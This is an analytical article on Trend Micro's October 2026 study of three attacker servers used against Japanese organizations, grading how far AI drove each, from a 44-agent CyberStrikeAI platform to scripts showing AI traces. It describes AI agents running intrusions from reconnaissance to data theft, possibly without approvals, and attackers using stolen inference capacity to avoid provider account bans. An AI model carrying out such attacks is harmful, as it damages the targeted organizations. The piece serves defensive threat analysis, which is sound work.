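# How Trend Micro judged the role of AI in attacks on Japanese organizations in October 2026

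## The attacks on Japan and the question of AI's role

In October 2026 two researchers at TrendAI, the enterprise security division of the Japanese firm Trend Micro, published an analysis of three servers that attackers had used against organizations in Japan. All three held signs of artificial intelligence (AI), though in very different amounts. On one, AI software had carried out every stage of attacks, from finding targets to stealing data. The second belonged to a human operator who used a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, to help with planning and tool-building. On the third, the only signs of AI were in the code of the operator's tools and scripts.

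In Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the Japanese version of the analysis, Joseph C. Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa wrote that the entry points were still faulty settings and outdated systems open to the internet. The English version, *Not Only ARTEX*, says more plainly that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", a passage The Hacker News quoted in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

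Chen and Matsukawa drew their conclusions from attack infrastructure, meaning the servers from which an attacker runs a series of attacks and everything on them, including tools, scripts, lists of targets, results, logs and command histories. Such a server usually gives a fuller view than a victim's own records because it also holds the attacker's preparations and failures. Judging AI's role is still difficult, mostly because a log can show that a command ran at a certain second without showing whether a person typed it, a script issued it or a language model chose it.

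### A season of leaks

The analysis appeared on 23 October 2026, during a run of data leaks from the web systems of Japanese organizations. Many people already blamed AI. On 12 October, News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* reported experts' warnings that AI was making it easier for criminals to steal and exploit personal information. A week later, the security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae reported that it had found ARTEX, an AI system for autonomous penetration testing, on infrastructure that attackers had used against Japanese companies. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do.) The headline of GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) says, in translation, that AI was confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions. EconoTimes' *GMO Says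 ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) counted eight companies that had disclosed leaks in September or October.

The title *Not Only ARTEX* is a response to this news. The three servers TrendAI examined were separate from the ARTEX attacks, and Chen and Matsukawa's main point about them was that AI's involvement in attacks on Japan varied widely.

Trend Micro sells security products, and its staff had made large claims about autonomous attacks in the previous year. The firm's forecast for 2026 quoted Ryan Flores, its head of forward-looking threat research, who expected AI agents to find, exploit and make money from weaknesses "without human input" (Trend Micro, 2025). By August, *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (Trend Micro, 2026) was telling customers that machine-speed attacks were already real and that they needed equally fast defences. Trend Micro's *Redefining Enterprise Defense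 in the Era of AI-Led Cyberattacks* described a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, then claimed an "urgent need" for security platforms built on AI agents.

The October analysis is a little inconvenient for Trend Micro, given those statements. Two of the three servers had a human in charge, contrary to Flores's forecast, and a wish to sell AI-driven defences does not explain why the firm rated AI's role in them so low. The commercial interest is a better reason for care with the finding on the first server, which agrees with the forecast. Even the message about old entry points has some value to the firm, which also offers customers a diagnosis of their security risks.

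### The stages of an intrusion

Security researchers divide a break-in into stages. This helps in judging AI's role, because AI may do all the work in one stage and none in the next.

Attackers begin with reconnaissance, learning which machines an organization has on the internet and what software they run. They then look for weaknesses, such as software with a known flaw or an administrator's page that anyone can open. Because a suspected weakness may not be real, they test it. Researchers call these tests validation activity. A count of targets can therefore include organizations that attackers tested but did not break into.

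Exploitation is the step in which the attacker uses the weakness to get inside. The attacker then needs a channel for directing the compromised computers, known as command and control, and a way to keep access when the owner restarts a machine or changes a password, known as persistence. Data theft, or exfiltration, usually comes late. The Hacker News listed all of these for TrendAI's first server, along with automated reporting, which few intruders would bother with. Reporting makes more sense in software designed for penetration testers, who owe their clients a written account of what they found.

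Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Reports Nation-State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) stated that state-backed attackers had brought AI into more stages of their intrusions than in any earlier half-year the firm had tracked. This measures how many stages involved AI, so an attacker who asked a chatbot one question at each stage would score as high as one who used AI to automate every stage.

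### Scripts, agents and agent platforms

A script is a list of instructions that someone wrote in advance. For example, an administrator can use a script to check which of a company's thousand web servers run an outdated version of a program and list them. The script can run all night without supervision, and it follows the same steps every time. If a server responds in a format that the script's author did not foresee, the script skips that server or stops.

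An AI agent handles the unexpected answer differently. It is a program in which a language model chooses an action, runs it through a tool and uses the result to choose the next. The model receives the server's answer as text. It may take the answer as a sign of a different product, pick a second tool to check, and try something else if the check fails. Nobody wrote these steps in advance, and a second run against the same server might follow different ones.

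An agent platform is software that gives such agents their roles, tools and a memory of earlier results, and sets the order of their work so that one agent can test the machines another has listed. The platform on TrendAI's first server divided its work among 44 agents.

These definitions can combine in different ways, which causes most of the confusion in talk of "AI attacks". Automation does not require AI, and attackers were scanning the internet with ordinary scripts long before language models existed. A model can also write a script that then runs for months without the model. And an agent can choose every step of an attack while a person approves each one (supervised operation) or while nobody is watching (unattended operation). Supervised and unattended attacks could look identical to the victim.

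### CyberStrikeAI

The platform on the first server was CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool that anyone may download, run and alter. According to the security firm NopalCyber, it combines more than 100 security tools. *CyberStrikeAI uses artificial intelligence to launch automated attacks against Fortinet systems*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes AI models that automate every phase of an attack with those tools. Much of what the software does to a target is therefore what testers' tools already did, but it adds a model that chooses which of them to use.

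The tool's developer works in China. Will Thomas, a researcher at the security firm Team Cymru, told The Hacker News (2026) in March of an assessment that the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". But the developer's location is a poor guide to who uses the tool. Team Cymru suspected that the attacker it connected with the tool was a Russian speaker.

That attacker had targeted FortiGate devices, the firewalls that the American company Fortinet makes to guard the edge of a corporate network. The security firm Field Effect, citing Team Cymru, says the campaign involved more than 600 devices in 55 countries during January and February 2026. Amazon's threat researchers had disclosed the campaign before anyone connected it with CyberStrikeAI. According to NopalCyber, the attacker got in through management pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login check,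 and did not exploit any flaw in Fortinet's software.

The evidence linking CyberStrikeAI to those 600 devices is weaker than some headlines suggest. Team Cymru found that one of the campaign's internet addresses, which the attacker had used for mass scanning, displayed a CyberStrikeAI banner, the short text a program uses to identify itself to whoever connects. The banner is good evidence that the tool was running on a machine the attacker controlled, but it doesn't show how many of the break-ins the tool carried out, if any. NopalCyber wrote only of an overlap between the campaign's infrastructure and the wider use of CyberStrikeAI. Chen and Matsukawa had more evidence in October because they could examine the results and logs inside a server as well as what it displayed to outside connections.

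### Trend Micro's three grades

Chen and Matsukawa labelled their servers Cases A, B and C and gave each a grade.

| Case | Grade | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI-driven | An agent platform carries the whole attack workflow. |
| B | AI-assisted | A human leads, and a language model helps with planning and tools. |
| C | Limited AI assistance | Signs of AI appear only in how the operator's tools and scripts were written. |

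The grades rank AI's share of the work, not skill or damage, which can be greater where AI did less. The researchers called the operator in Case C, the lowest-graded case, "experienced" in the English text that The Hacker News quoted. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) pointed to the Chinese language as a common feature of the three attacks, but TrendAI had no evidence of a shared operator, so there is no basis for treating them as one group's progress from manual tools to AI agents.

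The scale's top grade concerns how an attack is run, while its bottom grade concerns how the tools are made. An attacker could have a model write all the code and then run it by hand. "AI-driven" covers both supervised and unattended operation, because a platform can carry out each stage whether or not a person approves the steps.

### What depends on the answer

The degree of AI involvement affects how fast defenders must react more than what they must repair. Robert McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, told reporters that the opponent in an intrusion may now be "a system executing a plan" rather than a person at a keyboard, SMBtech reported. Such a system can run around the clock, and one operator can run many copies of it. A security team that leaves its alerts until morning would be too slow for Case A, though it might not be for Case C. Closing an exposed administrator's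 page helps against both. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) similarly summarized research from around the Black Hat conference in August 2026 as showing faster attacks on a larger scale, still using familiar methods.

Governments face the same choice with public money. According to Computer Weekly, the Japanese government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan in June 2026 that calls for stronger defences against attacks using high-performance AI and for inspections of weaknesses in key government systems. The inspections are useful however capable the attacker is. How much to spend on countering advanced AI in particular depends partly on how common Case A is.

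In an operation like Case A, the attackers use the model throughout, so a language model provider that notices the abuse and closes the account may stop an attack halfway. In Case C, closing the account could come months too late, because a finished script runs without a model. An agent that sends a model one scan result after another would also be easier for the provider to notice than someone who wants help with a script, who resembles any other programmer. The Hacker News reported that the models behind the three cases are unknown, so nobody can yet say whose safeguards failed, or whether the attackers used a commercial provider at all.

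The grading of AI's role affects public estimates of the threat most directly. On 15 November, The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported around 1,000 servers since October, of which JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700. Most of them hosted AI tools such as ARTEX. The headline may not use "AI-driven" in Trend Micro's sense. A search for servers that host AI attack tools would find Case A but could easily miss Case C, where the operator ran ordinary scripts. A count of every attack in which AI helped at some point would include all three cases.

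TrendAI's results can't be used to convert one kind of count into the other. One of the three servers was AI-driven, but the operators had left all three exposed, and attackers who are more careful with their servers may use AI either more or less than these did.

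## Case A: a server that ran an agent platform

The operators had left their servers exposed, which gave Chen and Matsukawa evidence that no victim could have provided. If a company's web server receives a few hundred odd requests one night from an unknown address, the company's staff can see the requests, when they arrived, and how the server responded. They can't tell whether the sender tried forty other companies that night, which tool produced the requests, or whether anyone kept the responses.

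The attacker's server can fill those gaps because it holds the tools, the list of targets and the results together. An investigator can trace each organization from the list to the tool to the result, then compare organizations. Case A depends on this kind of comparison, because its main evidence is that files about 19 different organizations resemble each other. None of the 19 could have noticed this from inside its own network.

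A server is still an incomplete record, because the operator may have deleted files or done part of the work on another machine. Much of the content may also be ready-made files that came with open-source software. *CyberStrikeAI*, the guide to the tool by its developer, Ed1s0nZ, lists at least 12 preset testing roles and sample instruction packs on more than 20 subjects, as well as descriptions of the security tools. A folder of attack instructions may therefore show only that somebody installed the program. Results, such as files about Japanese companies, are better evidence because installing the program does not produce them.

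### What the researchers found

According to The Hacker News, the operator in Case A used CyberStrikeAI and its 44 agents to turn the stages of an attack into a "repeatable workflow". The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. The operator was active mainly during a short period in October 2026, when they tested at least 19 identifiable organizations for weaknesses, including at least 16 in Japan. The operator also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These details come from press accounts of the English report.

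Chen and Matsukawa described the most automated of the three servers as covering the entire workflow "including command and control", as The Hacker News quoted them. Attackers often use a separate program for command and control, but CyberStrikeAI has it built in, and Ed1s0nZ explains that agents can operate it in the same way as the other tools. Its presence on the server is weak evidence of skill, because the operator did not need to build anything special. It is also weak evidence that the operator used it, because every copy of the software at that stage of development would have had the same feature.

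The Japanese login pages are harder to explain as stock features. The feature list in Ed1s0nZ's guide doesn't include a generator for them, so the operator probably added one or asked an agent to write the pages. A fake login page in Japanese is of little use for stealing passwords from people who can't read it, so the pages support the view that the operator chose Japan deliberately. They are weaker evidence of autonomy, because a person with an ordinary chatbot could have produced them in a few minutes. TECH+ also described page generation only as a function of the attack platform, and did not report that anyone received such a page or typed a password into it.

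The pace of the work can't support the AI-driven grade by itself. The Hacker News gave no number of days for the short period in October, and since the analysis came out on 23 October, the period could have lasted up to about three weeks. Nineteen organizations in three weeks is less than one a day, which one person with ordinary scripts could manage. Nineteen in a single night would be much stronger evidence for the grade.

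### From uniform reports to an AI-driven attack

The most important evidence in Case A is a set of reports, one for each of the 19 organizations, all in the same format and accompanied by an index of evidence. In the passage that The Hacker News quoted, Chen and Matsukawa called the reports "outputs of a structured process run by the platform" and contrasted them with the ad hoc notes an operator might leave.

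The researchers' reasoning starts from the similarity of the files. The nineteen reports shared a layout and each had its own index, which suggests that a fixed procedure produced them. People who keep notes for themselves are less consistent. They write a page about the first target, two lines about the tenth, and often nothing about a target that led nowhere. The server held CyberStrikeAI, a program that could carry out such a procedure, so it probably produced the reports. If so, it must have received results about each organization, which means it had been used, not just installed. Because CyberStrikeAI works through AI agents, the researchers could then conclude that AI had driven the operation.

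The evidence strongly supports the inference that the platform was used, but supports further inferences less well. The 19 finished reports connect the tool to particular targets, unlike the banner in the FortiGate campaign. They would be hard to explain unless some structured process had run to completion 19 times.

The inference from a common format to an AI author is weaker. A careful person with a template would also produce uniform reports, and Chen and Matsukawa describe such a person in Case C. The human operator there had "established practices for automation and evidence management", according to The Hacker News, yet they gave that case their lowest grade for AI. Conventional vulnerability scanners also produce a report in the same format for every machine they examine, and did so before language models existed. The operator may also have run the tests by hand and then had a model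 turn the raw results into reports, in which case AI would have written all the reports but chosen none of the steps of the attack.

The presence of CyberStrikeAI on the same server makes all of these less likely. An operator who had a platform that could test targets and document them would have little reason to do the work elsewhere and copy the platform's format. But the platform also allows manual work. Ed1s0nZ describes a terminal for typing commands on a compromised server, a file manager for browsing it, and a list of discovered weaknesses that the user can add to and edit. "Run by the platform" could therefore describe an attack in which agents did everything or one in which a person did much of the work through the platform's own screens.

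To call the attack AI-driven, one has to show that a model chose the actions whose results appear in the reports. The reports might help if they record the order of the tests. Suppose two organizations have similar web servers, but one server gives an unusual reply to an early test. An agent might change its later tests for that organization alone. Reports that share a layout but describe different sequences of tests, each fitting what the target returned, would be good evidence of agents. If the sequence was the same every time, a script would explain the reports equally well. The published description covers only the layout. The index of evidence might show the sequences if it links each finding to saved output and a time, but the press accounts do not describe its contents.

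TrendAI's *Deep Research*, a page where the firm summarizes its own articles, describes the AI involvement in Case A as automation of the whole process. That grade also covers supervised attacks, so it does not establish that the attack ran unattended. Some reporting went further. The Hacker News opened its article by placing AI "in the driving seat" of some of the attacks, which could lead readers to think that no human was supervising them.

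"AI-driven" is probably the right description of Case A, because CyberStrikeAI is mainly meant to let a model choose and run tools, and somebody clearly used it on many targets. On the published evidence alone, "platform-driven" would be a safer label. The reports directly link the work to the platform, but their only evidence that a model made the choices is that the platform normally works that way.

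### What 44 agents could mean

The Hacker News and TECH+ both put the number of agents, 44, in their headlines. According to Ed1s0nZ, each agent in CyberStrikeAI is a text file that describes the agent and gives it instructions, and users can create or edit these files from the tool's web page. One language model can serve all the agents, with different instructions each time, so the number of agents is closer to the number of roles described than to the number of separate workers.

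The figure of 44 could count the agents available to the operator or only those that ran. It could also count the software's preset roles, though this is the least likely reading. The June 2026 version of Ed1s0nZ's guide mentions more than 12 preset roles and distinguishes them from agents. A role changes the model's instructions and limits its tools for a conversation, while an agent can receive part of a job from another agent. The guide gives no total for the agents supplied with the software and never mentions 44. All 44 may have come with the download, or the operator may have written some of them. Comparing the server's files with the matching public release would show whether the operator wrote any of the agents and how much the operator had adapted the platform.

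Whether the agents ran is a separate matter, because the tool does not use several agents unless the user tells it to. In the sample settings that Ed1s0nZ published, the multi-agent mode is off and a single agent handles the conversation. With the mode on, the user has a choice of three arrangements:

- A coordinator breaks the job into tasks and gives them to specialized sub-agents.
- A supervisor transfers the job to one sub-agent after another and decides when to finish.
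- A planner writes a plan, an executor carries it out, and the plan is revised in the light of the results.

Only the coordinator and the supervisor use the files that define sub-agents. If the operator chose the planner, dozens of specialized agents could have been on the server without being used.

The operator could also have switched between these arrangements from one job to the next, using several agents for one and a single agent for another. In *CyberStrikeAI v1.5.0*, the notes for the release that added the planner and the supervisor, Ed1s0nZ explains that users choose the arrangement with each request and that the single-agent mode remained available.

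CyberStrikeAI lets a user queue a list of jobs, which it runs one after another as separate conversations. In the sample settings, these queued jobs also go to a single agent. An operator who queued 19 organizations with the same instructions could well have produced 19 similar reports without ever using a second agent. The reports are therefore poor evidence that 44 agents were involved, though they are the best evidence that the platform was used.

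TECH+ wrote that the attacker had the 44 agents share the work, and The Hacker News referred to "delegating the work among 44 agents". Neither outlet explained how the agents were counted. If Chen and Matsukawa counted the agents that appeared in records of completed tasks, all 44 took part, as this wording implies. If they counted definition files, which is the easiest way to get a precise number, 44 is an upper limit on the kinds of agent that took part. Either way, the number of separate runs could be far higher than 44, because a coordinator can call on the same agent repeatedly.

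The grade does not depend on the number of agents. A single agent with access to all the tools could take an attack from reconnaissance to the final report, and 44 agents that each handled a small part would still need a coordinator that made sensible decisions. The number is also a bad measure of how many organizations the platform could attack at once, because queued jobs run in sequence and adding agents would not necessarily let it attack more.

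### Nineteen organizations tested

The operator may have tested many more than the "at least 19 identifiable organizations". The word "identifiable" suggests that the researchers counted only targets they could connect with a particular organization, and an internet address often belongs to a hosting company and doesn't reveal which customer uses it.

The number of break-ins may be much lower than 19. The Hacker News quoted the phrase "validation activity" for what the organizations underwent, and TECH+ used an equivalent Japanese expression. Some such tests only check which version of a program a server runs. Others prove that the weakness is real by making the server run a harmless command, which only an authorized user should be able to do. The phrase therefore doesn't show how many of the 19 organizations, if any, suffered an intrusion.

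The only figure for what happened to actual organizations concerns validation, which comes before the exploitation, persistence and data theft stages of the workflow. This is in some tension with the description of Case A as an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. The Hacker News listed the kinds of records stolen in Case B but gave no such list for Case A. The platform may have taken data from some of the 19, and the researchers may have kept the details private to protect the victims. Or the later stages may have been ready, but the operator had not reached them with any identifiable target. The reports do not settle this, because a platform can produce a report on a failed test as well as on a successful one.

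The platform's records would distinguish a weakness from a break-in. Ed1s0nZ explains that the tool labels each weakness as open, confirmed, fixed or a false positive. It records the computers under its control separately, as sessions of the command-and-control system. A confirmed weakness with no session would suggest a successful test that went no further, although an attacker can steal data through some weaknesses without opening a session. Published counts of confirmed weaknesses and of sessions would be much more informative about Case A than the number of agents.

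If at least 16 of the 19 targets were in Japan, at most three were elsewhere. The Hacker News did not say whether the operator's targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong were among these or came from another list on the server. It also reported that nobody knows whether the attacks reached other regions, presumably meaning regions beyond those it had named.

Press accounts do not name the 19 organizations, so outsiders cannot look for them among the Japanese companies that disclosed leaks in the autumn. Even with the names, a match would prove little, because one of the 16 Japanese organizations might have disclosed a leak in October that had nothing to do with this server. TrendAI counted 607 publicly disclosed security incidents at Japanese organizations from January to September 2026, or about 67 a month.

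According to The Hacker News, the researchers said attackers can now "try thousands at once", but the published account of Case A documents tests on 19 systems. These 19 may be what remained after the platform scanned thousands of systems and discarded most of them, which would fit the researchers' broader claim. Showing this would require a count of the systems scanned.

### Records that would show a model at work

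CyberStrikeAI keeps extensive records because it is meant for penetration testers, and it keeps the same records when an attacker runs it. Ed1s0nZ describes several kinds that would help establish what happened in Case A.

| Record kept by the platform | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Conversations and tool calls | Whether a model chose a command, and what it had read just before |
| Job queue, with the state of each job | Which jobs ran, finished or failed |
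| Transcripts of long conversations | Which agents received tasks, and in what order |
| Approval settings and pending approvals | Whether certain actions needed a person's consent |
| Command-and-control sessions | Which computers the operator controlled |
| Model settings | Which service and model the operator had entered |

The conversations and tool calls are the most valuable of these. Ed1s0nZ says that the platform stores all of them and lets the user replay an attack step by step. An investigator could use them to check the point that the uniform reports leave open. The record might show a tool returning an unexpected answer, a model proposing a different test, and the platform running that test a few seconds later. The timestamps could also show whether the work stopped at night or continued at an even pace, but a script can run all night too, so they would be most useful alongside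 the model's output.

An ordinary command history reveals less about an agent because it normally records what a person types into a terminal, while a platform starts its tools directly and may leave no trace there. Many tool results alongside an almost empty command history would suggest that the platform did the work. A history full of typed commands would suggest that a person entered at least those commands.

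In Case A, the stored conversations would be a better guide to the operator's involvement than the approval setting. A CyberStrikeAI user can require approval before an agent acts and exempt chosen tools from the requirement. If the operator had turned approvals off, the agents could have proceeded without consent, but the operator might still have watched and given new instructions in the chat. The operator might also have sent instructions from a phone while seeming absent from the server, because the platform can connect to two messaging apps, DingTalk and Lark. The stored conversations should contain those messages.

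Chen and Matsukawa listed logs and command histories among their material for the three servers together, without specifying which logs came from which server. For Case A, The Hacker News quoted the reports and the index as evidence, but mentioned no approval records, model calls or times of individual actions. The researchers may well have had some of these and relied on them for the grade, but readers of the press accounts cannot check this.

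Trend Micro is less likely to have had the complete records because the models are still unknown. CyberStrikeAI needs a model to work, and Ed1s0nZ tells users to enter a model service's address and a model's name before they begin. The tool accepts models from many companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and can use a second model to interpret images. A full copy of the server should have contained at least the model names the operator entered.

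Several things could explain the gap. The exposed part of the server may not have included the settings. The operator may have used a reseller, which can accept a request for one model and send it to another, so the model name in the settings is weak evidence of which model ran. Or the researchers may have known more than they published. Trend Micro's Japanese version has separate sections on what the analysis covers and leaves out, what remains unknown and how the firm handles the information, so the firm was at least thinking about these limits.

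A company that provides a commercial model may keep its own copy of the requests, which the operator of a server can't delete. Until somebody identifies the model in Case A, investigators don't know which company to ask for that copy.

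## Cases B and C: human operators who used AI

The press accounts list what the operator stole in Case B, but not in Case A. The Hacker News reported that the campaign lasted 24 days in August and September 2026 and that one intrusion reached a geographic information system (GIS), a server that stores maps and data about the places on them. The owner had left the server open to the internet with its default username and password. The operator took cadastral records, which register plots of land, as well as commercial records, Windows credentials and email data.

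An attacker doesn't need AI to log in with a default password, since manufacturers often print these passwords in the manual. The operator may still have used the language model to find the server or to sort through its contents afterwards.

The Windows credentials and email data may matter more than the maps. A map server is not meant to hold either, so the operator either found them there by chance or moved on to other systems. Stolen credentials can also let an attacker return after the owner changes the default password. The Hacker News wrote of "one of the intrusions", which implies at least one more, but gave no total.

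### AI services as a target

According to The Hacker News, the operator in Case B also targeted AI workflow platforms and inference services to get large amounts of inference capacity at low cost. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, which costs money every time because it occupies expensive processors. An inference service does this for its customers. A workflow platform is software that connects models to a company's documents and other programs, and it often stores the keys that let the company use a paid model. An intruder who broke into either could run models at someone else's expense.

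This part of the campaign shows only what the operator wanted to steal. A person can break into a server full of AI software without help from AI, so these targets are not evidence that AI carried out the attack and are no reason to raise Case B's grade.

The Hacker News did not say what the operator wanted the capacity for, or whether they obtained any. They may have planned to resell it or use it for further attacks. A platform like the one in Case A calls a model at almost every step, so the bills for a large campaign could be high. Stolen capacity would also make it less useful for a model provider to trace the abuse to an account and close it, because the account would belong to a victim and the attacker could switch to another stolen key.

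### The evidence for a human lead

The Hacker News reported that the language model in Case B sped up planning and tool-making, but did not name any of the artefacts that supported the judgement that a human led the campaign.

The claim about planning is the most revealing. Code can't show that a model helped someone plan, so Chen and Matsukawa must have had other text, such as a saved answer from a model, the operator's own requests, or a plan written in a model's typical prose. If so, the server in Case B held material more like a conversation than anything reported from Case C.

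A command history with corrected typing mistakes and breaks for lunch would show that a person entered the commands, but that person may have been copying a chatbot's suggestions. A plan that the operator had edited, for example by deleting three of the model's five proposed targets and adding another, would be better evidence that the operator made the decisions.

The researchers may also have relied partly on finding no agent platform, without which a server cannot run a campaign unaided. But an operator can run an agent on a laptop and let it work on the server through a remote connection. The server would then hold the commands, and the agent's own records would stay on the laptop. Whether Chen and Matsukawa could exclude this depends on how much the command history looked like human typing.

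The word "accelerate" is harder to justify than "human-led". Showing that a model saved time would require knowing how long the same operator would have taken without it, and the 24-day duration alone doesn't show that. A safer claim is that a model drafted plans and code that the operator would otherwise have had to write or find.

### Case C: ten months of attacks on edge devices

The operator in Case C worked for much longer. The Hacker News reported at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, aimed at edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. Edge devices connect an organization's internal network to the internet, and include routers, firewalls and the VPN devices that let staff connect from home. The operator also attacked servers running WebLogic, Oracle's software for hosting business applications. Yamaha sells routers to many Japanese offices, so the operator had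 probably looked at what Japanese organizations use.

The operator accessed these devices through published vulnerabilities, the devices' own management functions, or credentials in configuration files. The Hacker News described the choice of victims as opportunistic, meaning that the operator targeted whatever exposed systems they came across.

The operator's lists of WebLogic servers support this description. They included organizations in the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia, so Japan may have been one of several countries where the operator looked for targets. In Case A, by contrast, at least 16 of the 19 identified targets were Japanese. The Hacker News called the WebLogic lists "discovery lists", and an entry may mean only that the operator knew the server existed.

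Data from another attacker's server suggests that a group can list far more targets than it breaks into. Joey Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, examined 6,360 files that a group called UAT-10147 had left exposed. (This Chen works for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, and is not the Joseph C. Chen of TrendAI.) The files concerned 656,857 network targets, and the group had taken a high interest in 20,427 of them. The logs documented extensive scanning, but there was less evidence that the group had broken in and stayed.

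The experienced operator's "established practices for automation" suggest a set of scripts reused from one campaign to the next. Chen and Matsukawa also mentioned "evidence management". In the account of Case A, "evidence" meant proof of what the platform had found, so the phrase may mean that the operator kept well-organized results. It could also mean that the operator was careful about traces that might incriminate them. Which reading is correct matters for the grade, because an operator who removes incriminating traces is likely to delete a model's output as well.

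### Why the researchers limited AI's role to the tools

Trend Micro's Japanese heading for Case C mentions traces of AI only in the making of tools, so the researchers evidently found none elsewhere. The Hacker News overstated AI's role in Case C when it opened its article by calling AI "a key element" of all three attacks.

A model helped write tools in both cases, so planning is the main difference between the two grades. That makes the distinction unreliable. If the operator in Case C had discussed every campaign with a chatbot on a phone, none of those conversations would have been on the server, and the researchers would have found the same evidence. The grades may differ only because the operator in Case B saved their plans on the server.

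There are also good reasons to think the low grade is right. The lack of traces is evidence because agents would probably have left some during ten months of work. If agents had run six campaigns from this server, someone would have had to remove the prompts, model settings and agents' records every time, and an operator who left the whole server open to strangers doesn't seem that thorough. The researchers also said, in a passage The Hacker News quoted, that the servers at the manual end of their range were "used largely by hand by skilled operators", and the command histories may have shown this directly.

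"Limited AI assistance" is therefore a fair description of the evidence found on the server, but the operator used at least that much AI and may have used more. The evidence against an agent platform on that machine is stronger than the evidence against a chatbot used elsewhere.

Because of Case C's length, researchers could also check whether the operator's coding style had changed, if the server still held scripts from both January and October. The other cases don't allow this comparison. A programmer who wrote terse code without comments in January and long, fully explained code in October has probably started to use a model. If the style stayed the same, the supposed traces of AI might just be the way this person writes.

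### What counts as a trace of AI

The press accounts do not specify the traces in Case C. Analysts generally look at a script's comments and structure, and at any text that a model addressed to its user.

Leftover text of this last kind is the most convincing sign of AI use. Models often add conversational text around their code, and a hurried user may copy some of it into the file, such as a line labeling the code as the corrected version or a note about where to insert a password. Programmers don't normally write such notes to themselves.

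Comments are weaker evidence. Models tend to explain each step in complete sentences, even steps any programmer would understand, while people who write a tool for their own use often leave no comments. But people who write for others, as in tutorials or published tools, also explain each step, and models learned to write code partly from such examples.

The structure of the code is even weaker evidence of AI use. Regular formatting, descriptive names and careful error handling are typical of models' code, but also of good programmers' code. This is a particular problem in Case C, because an experienced operator with established practices might well write tidy code without AI.

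Fortinet used these signs in a case unrelated to the attacks on Japan. ASCII.jp's *AI関連文書を装ってマルウェア「AsyncRAT」を配信する攻撃キャンペーンを確認* (2026), an edited version of Fortinet's report, describes malicious files disguised as guides to AI. Several of the attackers' scripts were well organized and made heavy use of variable names (labels for stored values) in simplified Chinese. Fortinet concluded from these features that the attackers might have used AI to help develop the malware.

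"Might" is the right strength for that conclusion. Tidiness has the weakness just described. The Chinese names are unusual, since programmers in China often use English or romanized labels, but they are better evidence of the language of the person who wrote or requested the code than of a model's involvement. The two signs together are somewhat stronger evidence than either alone, though a tidy programmer who prefers Chinese names would produce both without AI.

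### How reliable the traces are

Talos's study of UAT-10147 is a useful comparison for Case C because its researchers also examined an attacker's server and published a count. Chen reported strong indications of AI-assisted creation in 209 of the 6,360 files, or 3.3%. The rest had mixed, inconclusive or potentially AI-assisted characteristics.

The 3.3% is a share of files, many of which were not code, so it does not show how much of the group's code AI wrote. The server also held target lists, password dictionaries, logs and recordings of network traffic. The 209 files are those with clear signs of AI help. Talos did not describe the other 6,151 as the work of humans, and the true number with AI help could be much higher.

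The share of files with strong signs of AI, 3.3%, is also a poor measure of how much AI contributed to the attacks. Talos had already reported in August that this group used agentic AI after break-ins. A researcher who knew only that share might well have given the group a grade close to Trend Micro's lowest.

Talos acknowledged that AI authorship is difficult to judge. Its researchers first used conventional programs to list the files, standardise the timestamps, match attack scripts with their output, and separate confirmed events from unconfirmed scanner results. This reduced about 15 gigabytes of data to a summary of about one megabyte, which the researchers then analysed with language models. According to Chen, the models were particularly good at describing what a script did, building timelines and explaining why an attempt had failed. Chen said that judgements about AI-assisted authorship,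 like guesses about the attacker's intentions and next moves, needed much more human review because the risk of unsupported inference was higher.

The study was not a controlled test of AI-code detection, and it gives no error rate for its count of 209. Nobody outside the group knows who wrote the files, so outsiders cannot check the count. A controlled test would use programs known to be written by people or by models, preferably for the same tasks. The testers would hide the labels and count how many AI-written programs a method recognized and how many human-written ones it wrongly flagged.

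The second number, the false positive rate, is especially important when few files show signs of AI. A method that wrongly flagged 3.3% of human-written files would flag about 209 of 6,360 even if AI had written none of them. False positives are unlikely to explain Talos's result, because Talos had other evidence that the group used AI and its researchers applied the label only when the indications were strong. But a vendor that finds a few scripts that look AI-written on a server, and knows nothing else about the operator's use of AI, needs to rule out false positives.

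The meaning of a flag also depends on how common AI-written code is. In an invented example, a method checks 1,000 scripts, recognizing 80% of those written by AI and wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If AI wrote 100 of the scripts, the method flags 80 of them and 90 written by humans, so more than half the flags are wrong. If AI wrote 500, the method flags 400 of them and 50 written by humans, so almost nine flags in ten are right. As more programmers use AI, a flag becomes more reliable but less informative about the attacker, because most other people who write code use AI too.

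Attackers' scripts are harder to judge than a clean set of test programs. Operators can remove much of what analysts look for by deleting comments and renaming variables, and they may do this for reasons other than hiding AI use, such as fitting new code into an older tool. Coding style also varies between models, so a method that works well on one model's output may do worse on another's. In Case C the model is unknown, so the researchers had no obvious sample to compare the scripts with.

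Even a perfect detector of AI-written code could not show whether the attacker who used a script had also created it. Attackers copy from each other and from public sources, and the server that Talos examined held published demonstrations of known weaknesses as well as the group's own material. An attacker who has never used a model could have AI-written code on their server because they downloaded a script that someone else made with one. To show that the operator in Case C used AI personally, the traces would have to be in code that only this operator had, such as a script that names their own servers or targets.

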